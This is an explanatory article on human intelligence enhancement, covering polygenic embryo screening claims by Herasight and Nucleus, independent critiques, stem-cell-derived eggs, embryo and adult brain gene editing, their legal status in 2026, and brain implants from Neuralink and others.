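The best-documented commercial score belongs to Herasight, an American company that began selling embryo screening in 2025. Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* reported the company's claim that parents could gain 6 to 9 IQ points. *Within-family validation of a new polygenic predictor of general cognitive ability*, a Herasight preprint from the same year, tested the score on volunteers in UK Biobank, a database of genetic and health information on about half a million British people. The score explained 16.4 percent of the variation in the volunteers' results on a short reasoning test. When Herasight compared 4,642 pairs of siblings, the share due to direct effects was about 12.6 percent, which implies a gain of 5.8 IQ points from choosing among ten embryos.

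Herasight then raises this figure to correct for noise in the UK Biobank test. The test has only 13 questions and takes a few minutes, so luck and tiredness affect the results a lot. When people take it twice, their scores correlate at only about 0.61. A genetic score can't predict that noise, so it looks less accurate than it is. Dividing 12.6 percent by 0.61 gives about 21 percent, and adding a smaller group of American children brings the estimate to about 20 percent. At that accuracy, the table gives 7.3 points for the best of ten embryos. Nine points, which a Herasight scientist said was possible according to Fechtel, would take just over 20 embryos.

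The correction is standard, and it makes sense here because parents care more about a child's ability than about the child's luck on one short test. A more serious problem is that Herasight keeps the details of its score secret. When it submitted the work to a journal, all three reviewers initially asked for the full algorithm. The company refused for commercial reasons, and one reviewer strongly recommended rejection. The editor published the paper anyway, but acknowledged that nobody could independently verify the accuracy figures. Herasight also ran the same tests on a score built from public data, and says its conclusions about siblings hold there too.

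### The claim of 14 points

Nucleus Genomics launched its embryo service in June 2025 for $5,999, according to Scientific American's *The Myth of the Designer Baby*. In September 2026 it published a technical document on a new set of models, and in November news reports highlighted a figure of 14.3 IQ points. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* explains that this is the expected difference between the highest- and lowest-scoring of ten embryos. Hardly any parents would otherwise have picked the lowest-scoring embryo, so a comparison with an average embryo is more informative, and the company estimates that gain at about 7.2 points.

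The formula's results match Nucleus's figures. The company says its model explains about 19 percent of the variation in intelligence in its tests on siblings. With ten embryos, the formula then gives a gain of 7.1 IQ points and a gap of 14.2 points between the highest- and lowest-scoring embryos.

For a true gain of 14.3 points from ten embryos, the score would have to explain about 77 percent of the variation in IQ. Recent whole-genome studies suggest that all the variants they can measure account for only 33 to 40 percent. With Nucleus's present accuracy, parents would need about 600 embryos for the same gain.

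The two companies' estimates are close, but both rest mainly on siblings from UK Biobank, so anything unusual about those volunteers would affect both. Astral Codex Ten reports that Herasight called Nucleus's predictions misleading and unreliable in 2025, before Nucleus released the new models.

An American advertising watchdog, the National Advertising Division, agreed with some of the criticism. In September 2026 it recommended that Nucleus change or drop several claims, because the company's evidence did not show that it could accurately identify which embryo would have the highest IQ as an adult. The Biotech Times' *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims* (2026) reports that Nucleus will appeal. Even if the watchdog is right, choosing embryos by score could still produce a real average gain. If Nucleus's 19 percent is right and a couple has two embryos, the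 one with the higher score would become the more intelligent adult about 64 percent of the time, which is better than chance but which few people would call accurate. CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing* (2026) reports that Nucleus was still offering predictions of intelligence in December.

### What independent geneticists say

In The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, the geneticist Sasha Gusev, a persistent critic of these services, calculates that parents choosing among ten embryos could gain about 6 IQ points with the best score that anyone could build by the usual methods. This assumes that common variants directly explain 14 percent of the variation in IQ, the upper limit suggested by a large study of siblings. The published scores of the time explained only 4.9 percent of the variation between siblings,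 which gives a gain of less than 4 points.

Herasight's 20 percent is above this ceiling mostly because it is corrected for noisy tests, while Gusev's 14 percent is not. Without the correction, Herasight's figure is 12.6 percent. Gusev and the companies therefore differ by only an IQ point or two on how much choosing among ten embryos could add. They disagree more about whether that gain is worth having. Gusev observes that when one person takes an IQ test twice within a month, the two results differ by 8 points on average. That is a good reason for a parent not to expect a visible difference in one child, but it is less relevant to a large programme, where the noise would average out and the gain would remain.

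Gusev also points to an unexplained result. In UK Biobank, the variants that seem to raise intelligence in the people who carry them tend to go with lower intelligence in those people's children when the children don't inherit them. The correlation between the two effects was about −0.59. He doubts that genes work in opposite directions in parents and children, and suspects some hidden bias in the data. If he is right, the scores contain errors that geneticists don't yet understand, and some of these could carry over into the next generation.

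Medical bodies advise against polygenic embryo screening for now. The American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics does not recommend it even for disease, according to Medical Xpress (2024). The American Society for Reproductive Medicine says in *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (2025) that parents should not use it to select for non-medical traits. Both bodies want evidence that screening makes children better off, which a formula can't provide.

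### What reduces the gain in practice

Few couples have ten healthy embryos to choose from, and Gusev calls that number optimistic. Many have two or three, especially if the woman is in her late thirties or older. With two embryos and an R² of 0.20, the gain is 2.7 points.

The best embryo may also fail to implant, or the pregnancy may miscarry. The parents then have to try the second best, and perhaps the third. If each transfer has a 60 percent chance of leading to a birth, the expected gain falls from 7.3 points to 5.9 with ten embryos, and from 5.5 to 3.7 with five. A couple could make up for this with more rounds of treatment, but each round would cost money and put the woman through hormones and surgery again.

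Parents usually care about more than intelligence. In the interview *How Much Can Embryo Selection Increase IQ?*, Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight says that most parents do not simply choose the embryo with the highest predicted IQ. If parents gave equal weight to intelligence and to an unrelated health score, the gain from choosing among ten embryos would fall from 7.3 IQ points to about 5.2.

The scores are less accurate for people without European ancestry, because most of the volunteers in the genetic studies were of European descent. A variant in a score often has no effect itself but tends to be inherited with a nearby variant that does, and the two may be inherited together less often in other populations. Among American children, Herasight found that the effect of its score was 66 percent as large in African Americans as in European Americans, which would reduce the gain from ten embryos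 to 4.8 points. In East Asian Americans the effect was 59 percent as large, which would reduce the gain to 4.3 points, but the company had tested only 136 of them. Larger studies in Africa and Asia could close much of this gap.

Choosing embryos for intelligence also changes any trait that shares genes with it. *Disorder-Specific Genetic Effects Drive the Associations Between Psychopathology and Cognitive Functioning* compared siblings and found that those with a higher polygenic score for autism did slightly better on tests of general cognitive ability at 16. Herasight found that children with higher polygenic scores for intelligence had fewer symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and, if anything, slightly fewer autistic symptoms. But this part of its research compared unrelated children, so differences between their families may explain some of the benefit.

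Small gains should have small side effects. Even with the correlation of 0.2 that Benson-Tilsen cites for autism, a gain of 7 points would raise autistic traits by only about a tenth of a standard deviation, too little to notice in a single child.

### The distance to Einstein

Suppose a couple is so gifted that their average embryo would grow up to have an IQ of 145. Selecting from ten embryos, an unusually large number, would raise the expected IQ to about 152. That is at least 28 points below Wei Dai's estimate for people like von Neumann, which was at least 180, and 53 points below Benson-Tilsen's target of 205. A few children of such couples would score much higher than 152 by chance, as some children of gifted parents always have.

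Better scores would not close the gap. *Embryo selection*, an analysis first written when the best score offered about 3 points, estimated that selecting from ten embryos on common variants could add at most 9 points. Even selecting from a hundred embryos with a score that explained 40 percent of the variation would add only 17. The gain is limited because, apart from the occasional new mutation, an embryo can only have favourable variants that at least one parent carries.

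Selection might still do some good on a large scale. If every child in a population gained 7 points, the proportion with an IQ above 145 would more than triple, because small shifts in the average have large effects at the extremes. This would help bring about the world Benson-Tilsen hopes for, with many more capable scientists. But a gain for every child would require nearly every couple to use IVF. If parents selected embryos for one birth in 50, the number of people above 145 would rise by only about 5 percent.

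The gains would add up if the selected children had children with one another and selected again. Going from an IQ of 100 to 205 at 7.3 points per generation would take about 14 generations, or more than 400 years. Supporters who want people more intelligent than Einstein therefore put their hopes in gene editing, or in running those generations in a laboratory dish.

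## Editing embryos and making eggs from stem cells

If the effects of genes add up, a person could be far more intelligent than anyone alive without having very unusual DNA. Suppose that 10,000 variants account for half of the variation in IQ, that each is as common as its alternative, and that all have the same effect. People have two copies of nearly all their DNA, so each person has 20,000 chances to inherit a favourable version, and the average person inherits 10,000. Each favourable copy would add about 0.15 IQ points. Someone with 10,700 of them would have an expected IQ of 205, which is Benson-Tilsen's target, although only 53.5 percent of their copies would be favourable.

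By chance, about one person in 400 would have at least 200 more copies of favourable variants than average, and probably nobody who has ever lived would have 700 more. Supporters of large gains therefore want to gather these variants from many people over several laboratory generations, or to edit them into the DNA directly.

### Eggs and sperm from blood or skin

The supply of eggs limits how many embryos a couple can choose from, and a family must wait for the children to grow up before it can choose among the next generation's embryos. Eggs and sperm grown from stem cells could remove both limits.

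To grow an egg, researchers first turn a blood or skin cell into a stem cell that can become any kind of cell. They then turn the stem cell into a primordial germ cell, the kind that develops into eggs or sperm, and surround it with helper cells like those of an ovary. The cell then has to go through meiosis, the division that shuffles a person's chromosomes and leaves an egg with one set instead of two. Finally, the egg has to grow and mature.

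Katsuhiko Hayashi and colleagues in Japan completed every step with mouse cells in 2016, as Azvolinsky reported in *From Stem Cell to Oocyte In a Dish*. The resulting pups lived normal lifespans and had healthy pups of their own. Hayashi's group later made eggs from male mouse cells, and Scientific American's *Mice with Two Fathers* describes the offspring.

Human eggs are much harder to make. The company Conception, which works with Hayashi, has come closest to growing them entirely from stem cells. Conception's *The first early human eggs from stem cells* (2026) describes growing thousands of miniature ovaries from blood cells. Some contain early eggs that have begun meiosis, each inside its own layer of support cells. These eggs still have to grow to the stage at which a fertility doctor would collect them. Langtree's *Conception Grows First Early Human Eggs From Stem Cells* (2026) reprints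 the company's plans to follow this growth step with animal studies and safety tests. Conception expects the growth step to be "quite doable" because it has already managed it with donated human tissue.

In 2025, Paula Amato and colleagues in Oregon took a shortcut by putting the nucleus of a skin cell into a donor's egg and making the nucleus discard half of its chromosomes. Saey reports in *Scientists made human egg cells from skin cells* that the chromosomes do not yet divide up properly. In Scimex's *Human eggs made from skin cells can be fertilised*, Roger Sturmey of the University of Hull called the success rates comparatively low. The method also uses up a donor's egg for every egg it makes, so it would not supply the hundreds that large-scale selection needs.

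Research on making sperm from stem cells is at a similar stage. A University of Pennsylvania team combined human stem cells with cells from mouse testes and transplanted them into live mice. According to EARA's *Human and monkey stem cells develop into early sperm in mice*, some of the cells began meiosis but none matured. Others have claimed to make human sperm in the laboratory. *Male infertility and the premature commercialisation of in vitro spermatogenesis* (Delange, 2026) discusses the remaining scientific and safety problems.

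Even an egg with the right chromosomes might not be healthy. Eggs and sperm carry chemical marks that switch certain genes off, in a different pattern for each parent. If the laboratory gets these marks wrong, an embryo can develop badly even though its DNA is normal, and the usual genetic tests would not show why.

### Generations in a dish

If eggs and sperm made from stem cells worked, a laboratory could breed several generations of embryos without waiting for anyone to grow up. It would score embryos from several couples, take stem cells from the highest-scoring ones, grow eggs and sperm from those cells, and combine them to make new embryos. After several rounds, a doctor would transfer one embryo to the womb.

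*Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014) estimated how much IQ this could add. The right-hand column below shows the same calculation for a score that explains 20 percent of the variation in IQ, about as much as the best commercial scores explain.

| Selection | Shulman and Bostrom's maximum gain | With a 20 percent score |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 2 embryos | 4.2 | 2.7 |
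| Best of 10 | 11.5 | 7.3 |
| Best of 100 | 18.8 | 11.9 |
| Best of 1,000 | 24.3 | 15.4 |
| Best of 10, for 5 generations | Under 65 | Under 37 |
| Best of 10, for 10 generations | Under 130 | Under 73 |

Shulman and Bostrom estimated that choosing the best of ten embryos would gain 11.5 IQ points. They assumed that the predicted IQs of one couple's embryos have a standard deviation of 7.5 points, which requires a genetic score that explains half of the variation in IQ. No existing score comes close to that. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* later gave a lower ceiling of 9 points because common variants explain only about a third of the variation.

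Shulman and Bostrom made clear that the figures for repeated rounds are upper limits. Each round reduces the differences between embryos, so the next round has less to choose from. If every round gained 10 percent less than the one before, ten rounds with today's best scores would add about 48 points instead of 73.

The score would also become less accurate, because meiosis would gradually separate many of the variants in it from the nearby variants that affect intelligence. Geneticists would normally correct this by testing people and recalculating the score, but these embryos would never grow into people who could be tested. Errors in the score would also add up, because each round of selection favours embryos that the score overrates.

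Inbreeding is another constraint. Repeatedly crossing the descendants of one couple would bring together variants that are harmful only when a person has two copies. A laboratory could avoid this by starting with many unrelated people. After five rounds of crossing separate lines, a child could have 32 genetic ancestors instead of two parents. Each ancestor would contribute only about 3 percent of the child's DNA, so many couples would not consider the child their own.

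Shulman and Bostrom expected embryo selection alone to have significant but not drastic effects over 50 years, and expected eggs made from stem cells to make much larger changes possible. Shulman did this work as a research fellow at MIRI, which announced it in *New Paper* (2013), so the institute's interest in this method is much older than its campaign for a halt.

### Choosing chromosomes, and editing in rounds

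Choosing a whole embryo means accepting its worse chromosomes along with its better ones. Chromosome selection would avoid this by assembling an egg or sperm from the better chromosome of each of a parent's 23 pairs. With today's best scores, doing so for both parents would add roughly 25 IQ points in one generation. A couple would need about ten million embryos to gain as much by choosing among them. But chromosome selection would require a laboratory to identify each chromosome without destroying it and then move it undamaged into another cell.

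The reading list on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* includes two other shortcuts. One is iterated meiotic selection, in which researchers would put cells through meiosis, choose the best of the resulting cells, fuse them in pairs and repeat the process, without making an embryo each time. This depends on controlling meiosis in a dish. Wyss Institute's *Recapitulating egg and sperm development in the dish* describes how researchers at Harvard used added genes and drugs to start meiosis in live human stem cells.

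The other shortcut is iterated editing. Researchers would change a few letters of DNA in some stem cells, grow each cell into a colony, read each colony's DNA, and keep one with the right changes and no others. They would then edit that colony again. An embryo has too few cells for this, and a mistake in one could affect a child, whereas a laboratory can throw away a bad colony. But the researchers would eventually have to turn the edited cells into a healthy egg or sperm, so this method also needs the steps that are still missing.

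### Making hundreds of changes

Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues note in *Heritable polygenic editing* (2025) that a single variant usually shifts a trait by less than about 1 percent of its standard deviation. For IQ, that is less than 0.15 points per copy, so editing both copies at ten sites would add at most 3 points. Raising IQ from the average of 100 to 205 would take at least 700 changed copies.

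The best-known editing tool, CRISPR-Cas9, uses a short guide molecule to find a stretch of DNA and an enzyme to cut both of its strands. The cell repairs the cut, often losing some letters and occasionally a large piece of the chromosome. Base editing causes less damage because it chemically converts one letter into another without cutting both strands.

In June 2026, researchers at Columbia University edited early human embryos in this way, causing far less chromosome damage than earlier experiments with CRISPR-Cas9 had. Dieter Egli, who led the work, thinks the technique is not yet ready for use in reproduction, according to D'Agostino. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Taking a closer look at recent reporting on gene-edited embryos* adds that Kathy Niakan published another base-editing study in *Nature* a few weeks later. She aimed to disable a gene and learn what it does in early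 development. Both studies are a long way from making hundreds of changes in an embryo that will become a child.

Base editors can also change the wrong part of the genome. Suppose each edit has a 99 percent chance of doing no harm elsewhere. Ten edits would leave about 90 percent of embryos unharmed, but 700 edits would leave fewer than one in 1,000. At 99.9 percent, about half would be unharmed after 700 edits. Iterated editing would help a lot, because researchers could discard the faulty colonies after each round.

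An embryo may also end up with genetically different cells, a condition called mosaicism. If a gene editor is still working after the first cell has divided, it may change one daughter cell but not the other. A clinic might not detect this by testing a few cells. If a fifth of the cells lacked an edit, a sample of five would contain only edited cells about a third of the time. The sample is also taken from cells that will form the placenta, and these may differ from the cells that will form the brain.

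Even perfect editing would not help if researchers changed the wrong variant. Suppose five neighbouring variants are nearly always inherited together, and only one affects intelligence. A polygenic score can use any of the five to choose embryos. But if researchers edit just one without further evidence about which matters, there is a four-in-five chance that the edit will do nothing useful, and it may affect something else. A score that works well for choosing embryos therefore doesn't show which variants to edit. Geneticists could edit all five, but this would create five times as many chances of an accident.

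### A model of editing against disease

Visscher and colleagues modelled the effect of editing up to ten variants for each of several common diseases. They did not model intelligence, and they assumed that geneticists had correctly identified the variants that cause each disease.

| Disease | Lifetime risk without editing | Predicted risk after ten edits |
|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 5% | Under 0.6% |
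| Schizophrenia | 1% | 0.1% |
| Type 2 diabetes | 10% | 0.2% |
| Coronary artery disease | 6% | 0.1% |
| Major depression | 15% | 9% |

They also predicted that five edits could lower LDL cholesterol, the harmful kind, by about five standard deviations. Effects this large are possible because a few rare variants protect strongly against high cholesterol and some of the diseases, and most people lack them. Depression risk, like intelligence, is spread over a great many variants with small effects, and ten edits reduced it much less in the model, so the model's largest effects don't transfer to IQ.

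Visscher and colleagues acknowledged the uncertainties and tested some of them. If they had misidentified the two most important variants for coronary disease, the factor by which editing was predicted to reduce risk would shrink by more than two-thirds. If a trait is healthiest near its present average, a large change could substantially lower people's chances of surviving and having children. Some heavily edited embryos might not develop at all. Editing people's DNA after birth might also become cheap and safe enough to make heritable editing unnecessary for some diseases.

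*Human embryo editing against disease is unsafe and unproven* (2025), a reply that *Nature* published in the same issue, argues that the technology carries considerable risk and that its benefits are uncertain. The Center for Genetics and Society, which campaigns against heritable editing, objected more strongly in *Briefly Noted*, under the heading "Eugenics in Nature". The critics are right that the model can't show that editing would be safe, since it assumes the hardest biological problems are solved. It does show how much editing could achieve if biologists solved them, which Visscher and colleagues think might take about thirty years.

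### Far outside the observed range

In large human studies and in breeding experiments with animals, most genetic effects seem to add up. But the human studies mostly compare people fairly close to the average. Suppose the true gain falls short of the predicted gain by the square of the prediction divided by 200. A predicted gain of 7 points would then be 6.75, a difference no parent would notice, but a predicted gain of 105 points would be only about 50, and adding further favourable variants would make the person less intelligent.

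Interactions between genes could cause a shortfall of this kind. For example, one variant might help brain cells form more connections, and another might help them keep connections. Either might be useful alone, but a person with hundreds of such variants might have too many connections for the brain to work well. An interaction that only matters when many rare variants occur together would hardly appear in today's data, because almost nobody has the combination.

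Supporters can point to farm animals in reply. Researchers who raised chickens of a 1957 breed and a 2005 meat breed on the same feed found that the modern birds weighed more than four times as much at eight weeks. Breeders had moved the average far beyond the original range, so the genetic gains did not run out after the first few steps. But fast-growing chickens are prone to lameness and heart failure. The breeders also weighed real birds in every generation and bred from those that did well, while a laboratory that selected embryos for ten rounds would rely on predictions throughout.

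The effects on health are hard to predict for similar reasons. Some variants protect against one disease while raising the risk of another. A disease that affects 1 percent of people might share a few genes with intelligence, so that each standard deviation of extra intelligence moves people a tenth of a standard deviation towards the disease. A gain of seven standard deviations would then raise the risk to about 5 percent. If the shared genes worked in the other direction, the risk would fall to about 0.12 percent. Geneticists would also have no health records of 50-year-olds with such unusual combinations of genes.

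Nobody could test the predictions of intelligence in advance either, because a polygenic score is fitted to data from existing people, none of whom has an IQ of 205.

Visscher and colleagues suggest allowing only combinations of protective variants that already occur naturally, which would avoid much of this danger. They calculate that about one person in two billion has all ten variants that protect against Alzheimer's in their model, so a few such people may be alive today. The same rule for intelligence would allow something like Wei Dai's proposal for more people of von Neumann's ability but exclude Benson-Tilsen's target.

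### Law and money in 2026

In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited in an attempt to make them immune to HIV. He broke national rules and basic principles of research ethics, and went to prison. The case prompted many calls for a moratorium on heritable editing, and in 2025 three organisations for gene and cell therapy proposed one lasting ten years.

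In the United States, the main obstacle is a condition that Congress has attached every year since 2015 to the law funding the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). It bars the agency from spending money to review trials in which researchers would deliberately create or modify an embryo to carry heritable changes. A company can't lawfully begin such a trial without the FDA's review, so the condition effectively bans these trials, although Congress could end the ban by leaving the condition out of the next funding law. NPR (2025) reports that some observers think the rules could change under the Trump administration, which favours deregulation and fertility treatment. Privately funded researchers are already allowed to edit embryos that they don't intend to implant.

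According to *Designing babies* (2025), Britain, Canada, scores of other countries and an international treaty forbid editing embryos for reproduction. British law also lets clinics use only eggs and sperm from people's ovaries and testes, which rules out selection over laboratory generations even if nothing is edited. Amato expects the United States' ban on genetically modifying embryos to prevent even trials there of her team's eggs made from skin cells.

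Some entrepreneurs are pursuing heritable editing anyway. Undark (2026) describes a meeting about it at Lighthaven, a conference centre in Berkeley run by the same organisation as LessWrong, as one sign of a growing commercial push. One of the entrepreneurs, Chase Denecke, co-wrote the article on iterated editing that Yudkowsky and Soares recommend. The Center for Genetics and Society's *The tech billionaires and rogue scientists moving to commercialize CRISPR babies* says his company, Bootstrap Bio, may have planned to begin human trials in Honduras in 2026 or 2027. The company closed in late 2025.

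Denecke says the company could not raise more money. According to ifeng's *What Kind of Business Are “Designer Babies”?* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report, he told the newspaper that few venture capitalists understand the technology or how anyone would sell it. A second company, Manhattan Genomics, broke up after its founders disagreed about where to operate. Neither company had published a scientific breakthrough.

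Other companies are still working on embryo editing:

- Preventive, in San Francisco, has raised nearly $30 million from investors including Sam Altman. It promises to establish whether editing can safely prevent disease before it sells anything.
- Origin Genomics, in New York, belongs to Cathy Tie, who also co-founded Manhattan Genomics. Stein (2026), in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*, reports that it is testing repairs to disease-causing genes in cells.
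- Nucleus Genomics is funding further research at Columbia and hopes eventually to offer editing as well as screening.

All three companies focused first on disease, at least publicly. The Berkeley geneticist Fyodor Urnov suspects that the real goal of such companies is often to improve babies. Robin Lovell-Badge, a developmental biologist at the Francis Crick Institute in London, thinks that embryo editing might have a future if researchers can show it is safe, but that most of the startups lack scientific credibility. He considers attempts to raise intelligence very unreliable.

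Work on disease would still give supporters of enhancement safer editing tools and some experience of how edited children fare. It would do little to identify the thousands of variants that affect intelligence. Finding those requires large studies of people's DNA and abilities, and such studies are legal almost everywhere.

Supporters might also find a country willing to host them. Visscher and colleagues cite an international survey in which 64 percent of respondents in India favoured editing embryos for intelligence, far more than in any other country surveyed. They warn that if some countries allow it, others may feel pressure to follow for fear of falling behind.

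## Enhancing people already alive, and emulating brains

A child whose parents chose or edited her genes today would probably not be doing research before 2050. Methods that work on adults would avoid most of that wait and let a programme choose volunteers whose character was already known. The reading list on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has two entries on such methods, one about editing genes in the adult brain and one about brain-computer interfaces.

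### Editing the genes of an adult brain

Before Chase Denecke turned to embryos, he wanted to edit the genes of adults. *Significantly Enhancing Adult Intelligence With Gene Editing May Be Possible* (Denecke and Korpan, 2023) proposes changing hundreds or thousands of genetic variants in the brain cells of living people. The plan was to start with alignment researchers and then "kindly ask those researchers to solve alignment".

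The treatment would use lipid nanoparticles, the tiny bubbles of fat that carry mRNA in the Covid vaccines. mRNA is a molecule with instructions for making a protein, which in this case would be a gene editor instead of a piece of the virus. The bubbles would also carry guide molecules to lead the editor to the right places in the DNA. A doctor would inject the bubbles into a vein, and a molecule on their surface would help them cross the blood-brain barrier, the layer of tightly joined cells that keeps most substances in the blood out of the brain. Brain cells would then absorb the bubbles and make the editor.

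Denecke and Korpan expected the same edits to do much less in an adult than in an embryo. They made rough guesses about five causes of this difference.

| Cause | Share of the effect that remains |
|---|---|
| Only some of the edits succeed in each cell | 50% |
| Some variants matter mainly while the brain is developing | 50% |
| Editors can't make every kind of change | 90% |
| Some variants are too risky to edit | 98% |
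| Editors do some accidental damage | 95% |
| All five together | 21% |

With the genetic data of 2023, edits that would add 30 IQ points in an embryo would therefore add about 6 in an adult. Denecke and Korpan thought better data would help most. Their model predicted that with DNA and intelligence test results from three million people, 2,500 edits could add more than 100 points to an adult's IQ. The model assumes that the effects of edits keep adding up far outside the range of existing people, which is as doubtful for adults as for embryos.

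Denecke and Korpan found no published attempt to make even hundreds of different edits in one cell. A student in the geneticist George Church's laboratory had made several thousand edits, but they all targeted a single gene that has several thousand copies. The largest number of different edits Denecke and Korpan found in one human cell was 31 with base editors and three with prime editors, a newer tool that can rewrite a short stretch of DNA. Both results came from a laboratory cell line that is unusually easy to edit. At their estimate of 0.2 points per variant, 31 edits would add about 6 points in an embryo and one or two in an adult. Doctors could give repeated doses of 100 edits each, but 2,500 edits would take 25 rounds, and the patient's immune system might learn to attack the editor.

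Delivery is an even bigger problem. Doctors can already edit genes inside the body, but mostly in the liver, which takes up lipid nanoparticles from the blood and so keeps them from reaching the brain. In 2025 a team in Philadelphia gave a baby with a rare metabolic disease three doses of a base editor designed for him alone. Alexander Sousa and colleagues (2025) corrected a harmful mutation in about half of the DNA they sampled from the cortex of mice. But they changed only one site, using a virus that is hard to give twice, and they injected it into the brains of newborns. An adult human brain is also about 3,000 times as heavy as a mouse's.

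The manager of a laboratory that engineers immune cells, commenting on *Significantly Enhancing Adult Intelligence With Gene Editing*, thought that choosing and making the edits were relatively easy and that the hard part was getting the editor into enough cells in a living body. Three years later, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen still described delivery as unsolved in *SFF’s HSEE grant round; human intelligence amplification projects I’d like to see* (2026), a call for research proposals.

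Even perfect delivery of gene edits might achieve little, because much of the effect genes have on the brain occurs before adulthood. One gene that guides young neurons into place is about 80 times less active at age 27 than before birth, so editing it in an adult would probably do nothing. But Denecke and Korpan point out that other genes, including many involved in the connections between neurons, stay active throughout life. About 84 percent of genes are active somewhere in the adult brain.

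Denecke and Korpan's figure of 50 percent for this loss is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. One sceptical reader thought that between 1 and 20 percent of the effect might survive. If 10 percent survived, a treatment that they expected to add 100 points would add 20, and if 1 percent survived, it would add 2.

A 2007 experiment gives some reason for hope. Jacky Guy and colleagues bred mice without a working copy of the gene behind Rett syndrome, a severe disorder that appears in early childhood. When they switched the gene back on in adult mice, many of the symptoms went away. But repairing one broken gene is much simpler than improving a healthy brain. Denecke and Korpan suggested a more direct test. Geneticists can predict a cow's milk production well from its DNA, so researchers could edit the variants that predict it in adult cows and see whether they gave more milk.

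In 2024 Benson-Tilsen optimistically estimated that adult editing could raise IQ by at most two or three standard deviations, or 30 to 45 points. A researcher with an IQ of 145 would then reach 175 to 190, around the level Wei Dai hoped for but below Benson-Tilsen's target of 205. By 2026 Benson-Tilsen doubted that adult editing could have large effects. Denecke had estimated a 10 percent chance that he would have something ready for human testing within five years, by the end of 2028.

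### What brain implants have achieved

Companies have made much more progress with implants, though for a different purpose. Ashlee Vance's *The Merge*, in LIFE Magazine, describes how Neuralink's device is fitted: a surgeon removes a disc of skull, and a robot sews fine threads into the motor cortex, which controls movement. Electrodes on the threads pick up the signals of nearby neurons. When a paralysed person tries to move a hand, software works out the intended movement and moves a cursor instead.

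Reuters reported that Neuralink had 12 participants in September 2025 and 21 in January 2026. *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* (Silverman, 2026) reports that Neuralink had more than 30 by November, and that American regulators had approved the larger trial a company needs before it can ask to sell a device. China’s regulator had already approved an actual device, an implant from the company Neuracle. Qian (2026), in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, called it the only implantable interface approved so far.

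Researchers measure the speed of these devices in bits per second. One bit is enough to choose between two equally likely options, so someone communicating at 10 bits per second can pick one target out of about a thousand every second. In a 2017 Stanford study, three paralysed people reached between 1.4 and 3.7 bits per second, as Popular Science reports in *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*. According to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026), one Neuralink participant passed 10 in his first week. People with working hands reach 8 to 10 with a mouse.

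Other groups have restored typing and speech:

- A paralysed person typed 22 words a minute with an error in 1.6 percent of words, as reported in Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*.
- A man with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses people, spoke through an implant at home for two years with 99 percent accuracy and worked full time. The details are in Constantin (2026), *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy*.
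- The first person to receive the Connexus implant chose her own words in a live phone call with her grandchildren, its maker Paradromics (2026) announced.

Paradromics also advertises more than 200 bits per second, at least ten times the rates in Neuralink's trials. It got this figure by playing tones to sheep and working out from their brain signals which tones they had heard. The figure measures how much information the device can carry, not how fast a person could think of something to say.

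### Why a faster connection is not a better mind

All these people could think perfectly well before the operation, and the implant gave them back a way to act on their thoughts. But Musk said in January 2026 that implants would one day augment "intelligence and senses and bandwidth dramatically", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *Musk Announces Neuralink With 3X Capability, Teases Blindsight Augment* (2026).

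There is some evidence that bandwidth isn't what limits people. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated how much information people produce when they type, play fast video games or solve puzzles against the clock. They got around 10 bits per second each time, although the senses take in about a billion. If they are right, Neuralink's best participants are already communicating about as fast as people can make decisions, and more bandwidth would mostly go unused.

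Sending information into the brain might help more than reading it out, and *Prosthetic connectivity* (tsvibt, 2022) suggests possible uses. An implant could give someone a sense of direction, or infrared vision. Benson-Tilsen considers most of these ideas to be augmented reality that requires brain surgery, since glasses could do nearly the same. A few are harder to dismiss. A mathematician might adjust a complicated calculation by thought alone while watching the result change, when adjusting it by hand would be too laborious. An implant could also feed a person the internal signals of a powerful AI system. These would look like static on a screen, but the brain might learn to use them.

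Benson-Tilsen mainly objects that nobody knows what the computer should compute. Programmers can write software that moves a cursor because they know what a cursor should do, but they have no comparable description of what would make a person better at philosophy or at spotting a flawed argument.

Several companies hope to avoid surgery, which would make it easier to test such ideas on healthy people. Sam Altman co-founded Merge Labs, which raised about $250 million in January 2026 to develop interfaces based on molecules and ultrasound. Constantin (2026), in *‘The pieces are finally in place’*, reports that Bridge Neurotech raised $13.5 million to read the brain with ultrasound. The Chinese company Gestala expects clinical data on its ultrasound device by the end of 2026, but the device is for chronic pain. Ultrasound usually reads the brain by tracking blood flow, which lags behind neural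 activity by a second or more, so it will struggle to match the speed of electrodes.

### Wiring brain tissue to brain tissue

Benson-Tilsen is more hopeful about interfaces that leave most of the computing to neurons. Electrodes in one part of the brain would detect when neurons fire, and wires would carry the signal to electrodes that stimulate neurons elsewhere. Nobody would need to understand the signals, because neurons learn to use the signals they receive from other neurons.

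He thinks a lack of space limited how much wiring the brain could evolve. The long fibres that connect distant parts of the brain, along with their fatty insulation, make up about a tenth of a rodent's brain but about half of a human's. Metal wires take up less space than these fibres and carry signals faster. If more long-distance wiring helped make humans intelligent, adding more might help further. But the brain may already have all the connections it can use, and people may instead need to learn better ways of thinking with them.

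Benson-Tilsen estimates that a major effect would take more than a million connections, while existing implants provide fewer than 10,000. Neuralink's has 1,024 electrodes. *2026 Annual Report* (McGill, 2026) describes plans for more than 25,000 by 2028, about a fortieth of a million. Some electrodes may also not work; in Neuralink's second patient, only about 400 (39 percent) did.

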